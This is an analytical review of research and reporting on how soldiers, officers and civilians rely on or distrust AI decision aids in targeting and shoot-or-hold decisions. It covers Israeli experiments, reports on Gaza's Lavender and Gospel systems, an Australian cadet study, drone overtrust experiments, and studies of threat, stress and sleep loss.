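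The gap may have closed because participants approved more of the AI's strikes, fewer of the human officers' strikes, or both. If only the second experiment supplied the source data, as the comment under Schneier's post suggests, the comparison is between two experiments whose participants may have differed. As in the invented example, if an explanation raises approvals of the AI's strikes from 60 to 70, the ten extra strikes could all be sound or all be mistaken.

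Civilian researchers have often tested explanations on a mixture of right and wrong advice, with less encouraging results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) starts from earlier studies in which people followed a wrong AI about as often with an explanation as without one. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. Explanations have not reliably reduced aversion to algorithms either. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, letting people adjust a model's predictions reduced their aversion, but showing them how the model reasoned had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

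The 2022 paper suggests that these disappointing results arise because people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves or accepting the answer. In its five experiments, 731 participants tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check. When checking took about as much work as solving the maze, people had little reason to check.

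A route through a maze is unusually easy to verify because everything needed is on the screen, which isn't true of targeting intelligence. Suppose a system recommends a man as a target because his phone has been in contact with known militants and has moved between addresses they use. An officer can read both reasons in seconds but cannot tell from the screen whether the man was using the phone or a brother had borrowed it. The explanation makes the recommendation more convincing but not much easier to check. By the reasoning of the maze experiments, such explanations should make officers more likely to approve both right and wrong targets.

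That is an inference, and some evidence points the other way. The experienced professionals in Hood's study were more accurate when recommendations were more explainable. The Israeli participants may also have used the source data to judge each case, which would fit the claim of more thoughtful evaluation. But an army needs to know whether explanations help officers reject more of the wrong targets before adding them to a targeting system, and not add them merely because they make officers more willing to use it.

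### Reports from Gaza

The 20-second figure comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers described a system named Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A related program named Where's Daddy? tracked men whom Lavender had marked so that the air force could bomb them when they entered their families' homes. The officers said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, while knowing that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

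One of the six reported spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The figure describes that officer's own practice, though the same officer called the human role in general a "rubber stamp". The claim has become broader in retelling. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader of Schneier's post, cites reports that "many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds".

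Another system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends places to strike. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, considered it unlikely that Gospel was as autonomous as press accounts made it sound. SIGNAL Media described Gospel as a tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. It also interviewed Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, who had taken part in deliberations where experts weighed the intelligence, risks, military gain and legality of an attack. The military could have deliberated carefully over some targets while rushing checks on others, particularly junior suspects, whom Lavender marked in large numbers.

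The Israeli military denies that AI chooses its targets. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, describes a standing procedure that always requires a trained and authorised human analyst to make the identification. Later reporting has continued to dispute how substantial such checks were. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) alleged that the military confirmed strikes at 80% probability with little human validation. *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, came out in September 2026 and is titled after the military's Hebrew shorthand for collateral damage. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reported that it draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier investigations. The film adds witnesses, but it is not a fully independent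 check because it shares a journalist with the 2024 report.

The military's replies to the film are hard to reconcile. On 11 September the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the allegations and said that nobody could verify whether the anonymous witnesses had served. Less than two weeks later, a military official told i24NEWS (2026) that targeting has seven stages, and that the interviewees had all served in the first and had no access to the rest. The official may have learned more after the film came out. If the later statement is right, the witnesses had worked in targeting but knew only part of the process. On 1 October, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reported a longer rebuttal in which the military denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the outcomes of strikes.

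Later stages could make a hasty first check less dangerous, but only if someone checks the target's identity again. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* (2026) points out that Abraham's own 2024 report describes an examination of collateral damage after the human check. That examination estimates how many bystanders a strike would kill, so it would not reveal that the target was also a civilian.

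Both sides describe a machine that recommends and a person who approves. They therefore agree on more than their language suggests, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argued when it compared the earlier accounts. They disagree about how much work the person did before approving, and the public record does not settle this.

### Why officers might approve what they distrust

The experimental results may not conflict with what happened in the war if the press reports are wrong or unrepresentative. If the reports are broadly right, something in the war must have overcome the reluctance that Israeli personnel showed in the experiments, and orders are the most likely candidate.

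According to Abraham, army staff checked a sample of several hundred targets by hand and found Lavender about 90% accurate. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists, and did not require them to examine why someone had been selected or to look at the raw intelligence. The officers' superiors had thus made the decision to trust the system, so an officer who disliked it could still follow the procedure.

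Orders can also settle the question of civilian harm, which made participants in the experiments most cautious. The NZ Herald reported Mimran's statement that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level target. It also cited the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, which put the number in the Gaza war at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. The IDF says that its assessments follow the law of armed conflict. When a commander has set a limit, the officer checks whether the estimated number of civilian deaths falls below it, whereas participants in the experiments had to use their own judgment.

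An organisation can also hide the source. The NZ Herald also reported that intelligence reports to senior leaders did not show whether the material came from human analysts. Abraham's sources said that staff treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". Participants in the experiments distrusted the AI because they knew it was the source, so a general who isn't told the source cannot react in the same way.

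Pressure to produce targets can also shorten reviews. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or three working days for ten people. At ten minutes each, the same team would need about 77 working days. An army that wants the whole list reviewed in the first weeks of a war must hire many more analysts or accept very short checks, whatever its officers think of AI. In a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, one officer recalled moving straight on whenever an attack fell through, because "the targets never end". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes hurried review to demands for quantity and analysts' fatigue as well as automation bias.

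Repetition is a weaker explanation. People may well stop checking a system that is usually right, but Abraham's sources place the heavy reliance in the first weeks of the war, before officers had months of routine use. Habits can form faster than that, though, and Dratsch's radiologists followed wrong advice after only ten correct suggestions. Officers approving targets also rarely learn that a man killed in a strike was not a militant, so they seldom see the errors that might make them cautious again.

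The participants may also have behaved more carefully because researchers were watching, as another reader of Schneier's post suggested. This would lower approval of strikes in general, but it would produce the gap between sources only if it made people more careful about the AI in particular. That is possible, since the project page already mentions reports about AI targeting in Gaza, and participants who knew of the controversy may have felt that distrusting the AI was the respectable answer.

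Of these explanations, orders and workload have the most support, though mostly from anonymous testimony. They also suggest a limit on what any study of individual officers can predict. An experiment on source and approval can estimate how people respond when they are free to refuse, but not how often an organisation will let them refuse or how long it will give them to decide.

### The number of targets

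Shereshevsky believes that the greater danger is the number of targets these systems produce, even if every one is lawful. Shereshevsky developed this argument with the law professor Yuval Shany and acknowledges that it is theoretical. International humanitarian law never obliges an army to strike every lawful target. Armies have held back for moral or practical reasons, and often because they could not find or attack all of them, a limit that decision-support systems weaken.

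As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds one hundred legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. The system would match the year's total in two days, or in four if aversion led officers to reject half of its recommendations. Their caution would matter a great deal to the people it spared, but it would barely slow the campaign.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a related problem, which is that an AI-enabled workflow can determine which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives. Officers may examine each recommendation sceptically and still not see what the system filtered out.

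Shereshevsky and Shany propose tightening the rule of proportionality, which bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. When a decision-support system has helped generate a strike, the law could presume that the strike is illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allow such harm only for high-value targets. States would then have to agree on what counts as high value, and a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

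Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes the case about scale in much harsher terms and treats AI as the means by which Israel carried out a genocide. The army reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war (about 430 a day), more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014.

The article also contains evidence that complicates its thesis. According to an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, about 48 hours into the war Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, explained that too few targets had been approved. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told Halevi to bring down buildings. The exchange supports Ben Daniel's claim that a shortage of targets was holding the army back, but it also suggests that the government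 might have bombed heavily without approved targets. Shereshevsky writes that nobody has yet shown how much less destruction there would be without the software when enemies who hate each other fight in a dense city.

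## Shoot-or-hold decisions: Australian officer cadets, civilians and people under threat

The scenarios in the Israeli experiments had no right answers, so nobody could tell whether distrust of the AI prevented mistakes. In 2024 an Australian team gave officer cadets a task with right answers, set by a rule for opening fire. AI labels on the video made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly. In American experiments published the same year, civilians in a simulated drone war usually reversed their decisions when a robot disagreed with them at random. None of these participants were in danger, and the researchers who have studied how danger affects shooting decisions and memory did so without an AI aid.

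### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and co-authors asked 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy to imagine operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away, to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 clips, a stranger appeared near those colleagues. The cadet had about 20 seconds to aim a crosshair and click the mouse to shoot, or could let the clip run out.

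In the first series of clips, the stranger came out of a cabin in military or civilian clothes, holding a rifle or a camera. In the second, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or wrong labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that draws a box around each object it recognises and names it.

The cadets' orders allowed them to fire only on "positive identification of hostile intent". The briefing added that civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a weapon did not by itself make someone an enemy. The researchers scored each decision by the object the stranger produced at the end of the clip. They counted shooting as correct for a rifle or gun and holding fire as correct for a camera or phone.

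The labels therefore identified objects, but the rule required cadets to judge intent. Even an accurate "rifle" label could not show whether the stranger meant to use the weapon. Many cadets wrote afterwards that they had concentrated on cues they thought an AI would read badly, such as body language and movement.

The first 54 cadets watched clear footage. When the labels had no effect, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that the objects had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. Overall accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

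The object the stranger held had a large effect. In the clear clips of the first series, replacing a rifle with a camera divided the odds of a right decision (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong) by about 31. This estimate comes from a logistic regression in which the coefficient for the object was -1.72 on a logarithmic scale. A rifle was coded as -1 and a camera as +1, so the swap counts the coefficient twice. When the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong, predicted accuracy was 94% with a rifle and 32% with a camera. The camera had an unusual shape, and the researchers chose it because soldiers meet unfamiliar objects on real operations.

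In that situation, most cadets shot a person holding a camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the cadets as hesitant to pull the trigger. The researchers report that in the clear clips, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. But the balanced design implies that about half the strangers were unarmed, which would have made overall accuracy 82.5%, well above the actual 77.6%.

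The numbers fit if 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of shots were right. On that reading, the cadets shot about four in ten of the unarmed strangers in the clear clips and about half of them in the blurred ones. They were too quick to fire, and a good aid could have improved their decisions considerably.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The Australian experiment produced only a null result, meaning that its data are compatible with no effect. Evidence of no effect would also require the data to rule out any effect large enough to matter. The estimates are too imprecise for that, as their standard errors show.

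For the clear clips of the first series, the coefficient for a correct label was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about -0.41 to 0.41. When the researchers convert coefficients to probabilities, they double this one for a change from a wrong label to a correct one, as they do with the coefficient for the object. Such a change could therefore have multiplied the odds of a right decision by anything from 0.4 to 2.3. The same calculation gives wider ranges for the other clips.

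| Clips | Cadets | Coefficient for a correct label (standard error) | Possible change in the odds of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First series, clear | 54 | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.4 to 2.3 times |
| First series, blurred | 27 | 0.14 (0.30) | 0.4 to 4.3 times |
| Second series, clear | 54 | 0.44 (0.39) | 0.5 to 11 times |
| Second series, blurred | 27 | -0.27 (0.40) | 0.1 to 2.8 times |

With a wrong label, 32% of cadets would have spared the stranger with the camera. With a correct label, the range in the first row is consistent with anywhere from 17% to 52% doing so. At the upper end, correct labels would save an additional one in five of these people, and the experiment could easily have missed an effect that large. A more usual calculation for three kinds of label, which uses both of the model's label coefficients, gives a similar range for the first row, roughly 0.6 to 2.3, if the design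 was balanced.

The raw results show no sign of a large effect from the labels. In the clear clips, cadets were right 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. In the blurred clips, they did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2%) than with correct ones (69.4%). These averages could still hide an effect on the hardest clips, and so could the model, which estimates a single label effect for each series. Cadets hardly needed help to recognise a rifle, and any benefit from labelling the camera would be averaged with those easy decisions.

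Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making the range for the clear clips a quarter as wide would take about 16 times as many cadets, or roughly 860. If a study that size also found a coefficient of zero, the army could conclude that correct labels changed accuracy on the camera clips by no more than about five percentage points. A sample of 54 cadets is too small to support that conclusion. Dobos and colleagues call for more research, but they also write that the labels had "no real impact", which is a stronger claim than their data support.

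### Why the cadets may have ignored the labels

Dobos and colleagues suggest that their own briefing made the cadets sceptical by warning that labels might be wrong. They also suggest that people trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar technology, particularly when the object is in plain view. The cadets' answers support the second explanation. Most felt they had made the right decision even when they had not, and confidence was higher in the blurred round than in the clear one.

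The labels' error rate is at least as good an explanation. If each cadet saw equal numbers of correct, wrong and missing labels, as the balanced design implies, half of the labels that appeared were wrong. Because the clips were in random order, each cadet then had a 79% chance of seeing at least one wrong label among the first two. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after catching its first mistake. By contrast, the radiologists in Dratsch's study, who followed so much wrong advice, had started with ten correct suggestions.

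Dobos and colleagues present the result as a sign that under-reliance may be a real problem. But the labels were wrong half the time, so it was sensible to ignore them, and the experiment cannot show whether cadets would ignore an accurate aid. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use an aid that is right about 80% of the time.

The cadets also had time to examine the clips for themselves, and several found them slow. For the clear clips, 51.8% said that correct labels had not affected their decisions, but for the blurred clips, the most common answers were that correct labels had helped (37.7%) and that wrong ones had hurt (45.2%). People are poor judges of what influenced them, but these answers are another reason not to treat the null result as final.

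### Civilians and a robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that participants relied far more on much worse advice. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or allies, and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

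A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before either firing a missile or withdrawing. The robot agreed in half of the 12 trials and disagreed in the other half, whether or not the participant was right. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were correct.

To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. They also told them that letting enemies escape would lead to civilian deaths, so that holding fire also carried a risk.

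| | Students in the laboratory | US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, students' decisions to fire or withdraw went against their first identification in 61.9% of cases, compared with 66.7% for online participants.

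The robot disagreed with participants regardless of whether they were right. Among the students, about 72% of the choices it disagreed with were correct, so a student who always deferred to it would have been right in only about 28% of those trials, worse than chance.

The participants did not know this. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average, and their own at 2.85. Deferring to a more capable partner is reasonable, but they were wrong to believe the robot was more capable, and nothing in the task could correct that belief. They therefore relied on the robot more than its accuracy warranted, but had much less chance to notice this than the Australian cadets did.

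### People, pictures or the form of the advice

A warning alone can't explain why the cadets ignored their aid, because Holbrook and colleagues also warned their participants. The robot described itself as fallible and told them that the final decision was theirs.

The difference in participants could matter, since West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But civilians also behave very differently from one task to another. In the aircraft task, young members of the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 18% of the rounds where it was wrong. Even if their first answer was also wrong in half of those rounds, people who started with the right answer would have abandoned it only about 36% of the time, well below the rates in Holbrook's experiments. If cadets deferred to Holbrook's robot half as often as civilians did, they would still reverse about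 three in ten of their answers.

A better explanation is that the pictures differed in how much participants could check. A cadet could keep looking at the stranger's hands, and a participant in the aircraft task could check the wings against a guide, but Holbrook's participants had nothing left to check once the symbol had gone.

The difficulty of the decision, measured by accuracy, cannot be the whole reason. Cadets were right 69.4% of the time in the blurred clips, and Holbrook's students were right 72.1% of the time before the robot spoke. The two groups differed in how sure they felt. The students' confidence averaged only 55 out of 100, with 66 for answers they kept in spite of the robot and 49 for answers they reversed. Seeing the object for themselves, even in a blurred clip, seems to have convinced the cadets that they were right.

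The robot's humanlike features made little difference. In the online experiment, people reversed their answers 67.9% of the time with a version that had a face, gestures and speech, and 65.1% of the time with one that gave its opinion only in a text box.

The order of events may have mattered more. Holbrook's participants committed to an answer, heard a contradiction and then answered again. The Australian labels were on the screen from the start, and no cadet had to defend a decision against them. A label could have shaped a cadet's first impression without any visible change of mind. To separate the effect of order from that of the pictures, researchers could show cadets the same clips, remove the image, ask for a decision and then reveal the label.

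The subject of the advice could matter as well. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a robot understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some agreed with the robot's recommendation but credited their own reasoning. People may accept a machine's assessment of whether a building contains enemies and still reject its recommendation on whether to bomb it.

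The present evidence suggests that military users will rely more on an aid when they can no longer see what it is describing. Whatever their training, officers who confirm a target from an image that has left the screen are in a situation more like that of Holbrook's participants than that of the Australian gunners.

### Shooting at people who shoot back

Police research offers the best evidence on how danger changes the decision to fire. In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) tested 36 Dutch officers with life-size video of suspects who appeared suddenly. Some suspects drew a gun and fired, and others surrendered with empty hands. A cannon that could fire small plastic bullets at the officers was switched on in one condition and off in the other, and the officers knew when it was off.

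*The Anxiety Bias*, a summary of the study, reports that the officers had almost 15 years of service on average and that the cannon hit each of them five to seven times. They shot about 18% of the surrendering suspects with the cannon on and about 12% with it off. They also shot armed suspects slightly sooner with it on, after 467 milliseconds rather than 493.

Eye-tracking of 20 of the officers showed that they looked at much the same things in both conditions. Mistaken shots at surrendering suspects came about 100 milliseconds sooner than correct shots at armed ones, so the officers were probably firing before they had seen whether there was a gun. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxious officers acted more on their expectation of a threat and less on what was in front of them.

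This is one study with a modest sample, and being hit by plastic bullets is much less frightening than a gunfight. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* cites a meta-analysis in which years of service reduced the harm that stress does to shooting performance. The long-serving officers in the plastic-bullet study still shot more surrendering suspects when the cannon was on, so their experience did not remove that harm.

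Training under threat can help police officers shoot accurately under threat. In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had 27 officers shoot at an opponent who sometimes fired back with coloured soap cartridges. At first, return fire made all of them less accurate. After training, it no longer reduced the accuracy of those who had practised under fire. In *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, Li and Cui (2026) reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies and found that training improved officers' gaze and response speed but had limited effects on the accuracy of experienced officers' decisions. An army should not assume that soldiers who have learned to shoot accurately under fire will also choose the right targets.

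Experiments that ask for a mouse click may miss part of the effect of danger. In *Effects of threat on police officers’ shooting behavior*, a suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or an electrical one. When officers actually fired, they shot earlier if the suspect had the electrical knife, which was more threatening. This effect did not appear when they only said when they would shoot.

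### Memory after an interrogation

Soldiers may also have to judge an aid's report against what they remember. Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, tested the memory of 509 people at US survival schools, where military personnel go through a realistic imitation of capture. According to Talan, in *Eyewitness accounts highly flawed, study says*, participants tried to identify their interrogator a day after a 30-minute session. Of those who had faced the threat of violence, 30% picked the right person from a live line-up, compared with 62% after a low-stress interrogation. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* (2025) adds that people who were certain of their choice were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts.

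Here a general finding held in a military setting, but the effect was larger. Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory*, found that high stress reduced correct identifications, with an effect size of -0.31. The soldiers' drop from 62% to 30% comes to about -0.65 on a similar scale, twice as large, so anyone relying on the pooled figure would have underestimated how badly they would do. The gap from the pooled figure was probably smaller for other ways of testing them, since accuracy after the high-stress interrogation was 49% when people looked at photographs one after another.

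A later study, *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events* (Morgan, Southwick and colleagues, 2013), tested whether false information could alter such memories. The researchers recruited 861 Navy and Marine personnel at survival school. About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher entered the cells of 85 of them and showed each a photograph of someone other than the interrogator, while asking questions such as whether the interrogator had given them anything to eat. The researcher never claimed that the man in the photograph was the interrogator. In some conditions, more than half of those shown a misleading photograph later identified the wrong man as the interrogator.

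This shows that military training does not make people immune to false information about a frightening event. We cannot tell whether fear made the participants easier to mislead, because every group went through the same interrogation, leaving no calm group for comparison. The participants had also gone short of food and sleep, so fear was not the only strain on them.

### From danger to reliance on AI

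None of these studies of police officers and survival-school personnel involved an AI aid, so applying their findings to one requires several further assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

The police results suggest that people in danger expect a threat and act on that expectation. If a wrong "rifle" label reinforces the expectation, it should mislead a frightened soldier more often than a calm one. The frightened soldier should also be more likely to ignore a correct "camera" label, which contradicts the expectation. Danger would then increase automation bias for "rifle" labels and aversion to "camera" labels. A study that averaged over both labels could find no change in how often soldiers followed the AI, even if danger led them to kill more unarmed people.

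By contrast, people who are safe seem to lean towards holding fire. Holbrook's participants gave way to the robot less readily when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies, so they were harder to talk into killing than out of it. We don't know whether people would still be reluctant to kill if they were under attack themselves.

The memory studies lead to a less certain prediction, that frightened soldiers should rely more on an aid, but only if they notice that their memory is poor. Stress makes memory worse, and Holbrook's participants relied more on the robot when they were unsure. But the survival-school personnel who were certain of their choice were wrong as often as the others. Soldiers like them might reject correct advice as confidently as the Australian cadets did.

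The speed of these decisions also limits the comparison. The officers facing the cannon fired in about half a second, too fast to read a label and weigh it against the scene. An aid could influence such a fast decision only by raising or lowering the soldier's expectations beforehand. A box highlighting a suspect's hands might not help either, because the anxious officers were already looking in the same places as the calm ones.

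Many users of military AI are also not in danger themselves. The Australian gunner sat in a shelter, and a drone operator may be in another country. The cannon experiments are more relevant to an infantry soldier, or to a crew that believes it is under attack, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The gunner in the shelter would fear for colleagues on the screen, and neither plastic bullets nor a mock interrogation reproduces that fear.

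## Fatigue and time pressure: the Berlin sleep-loss experiment and what followed

Many military users of decision aids are in no immediate danger but are badly short of sleep. Hay expects sleep loss to make them rely more on software. Writers on medicine expect much the same of doctors. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch the errors of a generally reliable aid when they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* also lists fatigue among the conditions that make overreliance worse.

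In an experiment in Berlin, by contrast, participants who had been awake all night checked their aid more thoroughly than rested ones, and fewer of them followed it when it was wrong. Later studies support parts of this result but suggest that it depends on people having something to check and the time to check it.

### The Berlin experiment

In 2011, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology published an experiment in which 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within safe limits automatically. When a part such as a valve broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which the student controlled the affected part by hand. As lesser tasks, students also recorded the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicked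 on an icon as soon as it appeared, to confirm a communication link.

Half the students had an aid that diagnosed the fault and left the response to them. The other half had an aid that also carried out the response once the student approved it. Students could check either aid's diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs. The researchers told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

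Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half of the students did the night session first. Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with no aid in the first and last. The aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly over the two sessions before giving its only wrong diagnosis at the end of the last aided block of the second session.

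| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Share of the needed readings that students checked | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Self-rated sleepiness (1 to 7) | 2.4 | 4.7 |

Checking seems to have protected people. Among the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis by day, those who rejected it had opened every reading they needed. Those who followed it had opened only 61.5% of the readings they needed on average, and had been checking less and less as the session went on.

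The extra care took time and effort. By day, students clicked on the link icon faster when they had an aid. At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even with the aid, and they rated the work as more effortful.

Tired students also had more trouble with the return to manual, or doing a task unaided after the aid has failed or been lost. In the final block, students who had used the more automated aid took longer to identify faults at night than by day, while those with the simpler aid did not. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that heavy automation led to similar difficulty in a daytime version of the task, so fatigue probably worsens a problem that rested people also have. An army that may lose its aids whenever a data link fails should therefore worry about the most automated ones, even though they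 otherwise helped tired students the most.

### How fragile the main result is

Only eight students followed the wrong diagnosis, and they were split seven to one between day and night. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time (two-sided p = 0.037), just under the conventional limit of 5%.

A different choice by one student could have made the result statistically insignificant. If two students rather than one had followed the diagnosis at night, p would be 0.11. If six rather than seven had followed it by day, p would be 0.08. The two rates differ by 37.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 61 points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

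The order of the sessions is another difficulty. The wrong diagnosis always came in the second session, so the students who received it at night had first used the aid when rested. Those who received it by day had first used it when exhausted, and may have learned to depend on it then. The researchers could not test the same student in both states, because the aid's first failure could surprise each student only once.

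The figures on checking are more solid because they compare the same 32 people by day and at night, but the change was only five percentage points and three seconds. Manzey and colleagues report that between 21% and 75% of rested participants followed a wrong diagnosis in earlier studies with this type of task. The Berlin rate was within that range by day (44%) and far below it at night (6%), which gives some further support. On balance, it is reasonable to believe that one night without sleep did not make these students more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, but there is much less reason to believe that it reduced the likelihood sevenfold.

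### Why tired people might check more

The Berlin researchers explained their result with the psychologist Robert Hockey's model of compensatory control, in which a tired person tries harder to protect the most important goal and lets lesser goals slip. This fits the results from the simulator, where students kept finding faults accurately but were slow to click on the link icon.

However, the model did not clearly predict the extra checking. In earlier work by Hockey and colleagues, sleep-deprived operators had saved effort by looking at less information. The Berlin researchers thought their students might do the same by trusting the aid, and were surprised when they didn't. Because the model fits both outcomes, predicting which will occur requires another factor. The most likely one is whether a tired person treats checking as part of the main task or as optional. The Berlin students had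 trained for hours, had orders to check, and could see that a wrong repair would leave the alarm on.

The students also had enough time to check the alarms. In a 40-minute block with six faults, they spent a little over two minutes in total between alarms and repair orders, or about 20 seconds per fault. Most faults took only two to four readings to confirm. The Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets had about as long, but 20 seconds was enough in the simulator because its designers had put all the evidence one click away.

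Compensation should therefore fail when a person has been awake for days and has no more effort to give, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can check them, or when a decision must be made immediately. The Berlin researchers suspected that the extra checking might be limited to quiet work, where staying busy helps a sleepy operator stay awake.

The effect of sleep loss probably also depends on the type of thinking involved. *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), a review by Harrison and Horne, found that short periods without sleep do little harm to complex tasks that follow rules, apparently because people find them interesting and try harder. Lack of sleep does make people worse at handling the unexpected, revising plans and communicating with others. Recognising that the enemy's attack has made a recommended plan obsolete is closer to these tasks than to diagnosing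 a leaking valve, which follows rules.

### Later studies of tired people and automation

Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same simulator in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, a study NASA funded with long space missions in mind. To separate the effect of time of day from that of sleep loss, they tested people at 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. without keeping them up all night. Of the 49 participants on this task, those tested at 5 a.m. monitored the system more often. They also took more steps to check the aid's first wrong diagnosis than they had taken to check a correct one, while the 5 p.m. group did not.

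The extra checking barely helped. On average, 89% of repairs were correct when the aid was right, but only 17% were when it was wrong. The 17% figure did not differ significantly between morning and afternoon. Participants got 66% right on a later fault with no aid, so wrong advice seems to have been worse than none. They may have done so much worse than the Berlin students because they had less training. They had learned the simulator in 30 to 40 minutes and practised for five, whereas the Berlin students had a four-hour session and then had to pass a test.

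How much people check is thus a poor measure of how many errors they catch. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* is consistent with this. Sleep loss changed which information people relied on when choosing between gambles, without reducing how much they used.

A US Navy study is more relevant to armed forces. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 active-duty personnel awake for about 24 hours. All had trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. An aid circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each one. The aid made mistakes at a realistic rate, which the Navy keeps secret.

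| | Rested | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Confidence in own false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |

The operators did not rely more on the aid as they tired. Smith and colleagues conclude that overreliance did not change, but their Bayes factor of 1.01 means that the data support change and no change almost equally. The slight fall in overreliance could come from practice. Operators who first used the aid at 6 p.m., after an unaided session that morning, accepted 22.7% of its wrong cues while still rested, about the same as the whole group's rate at night.

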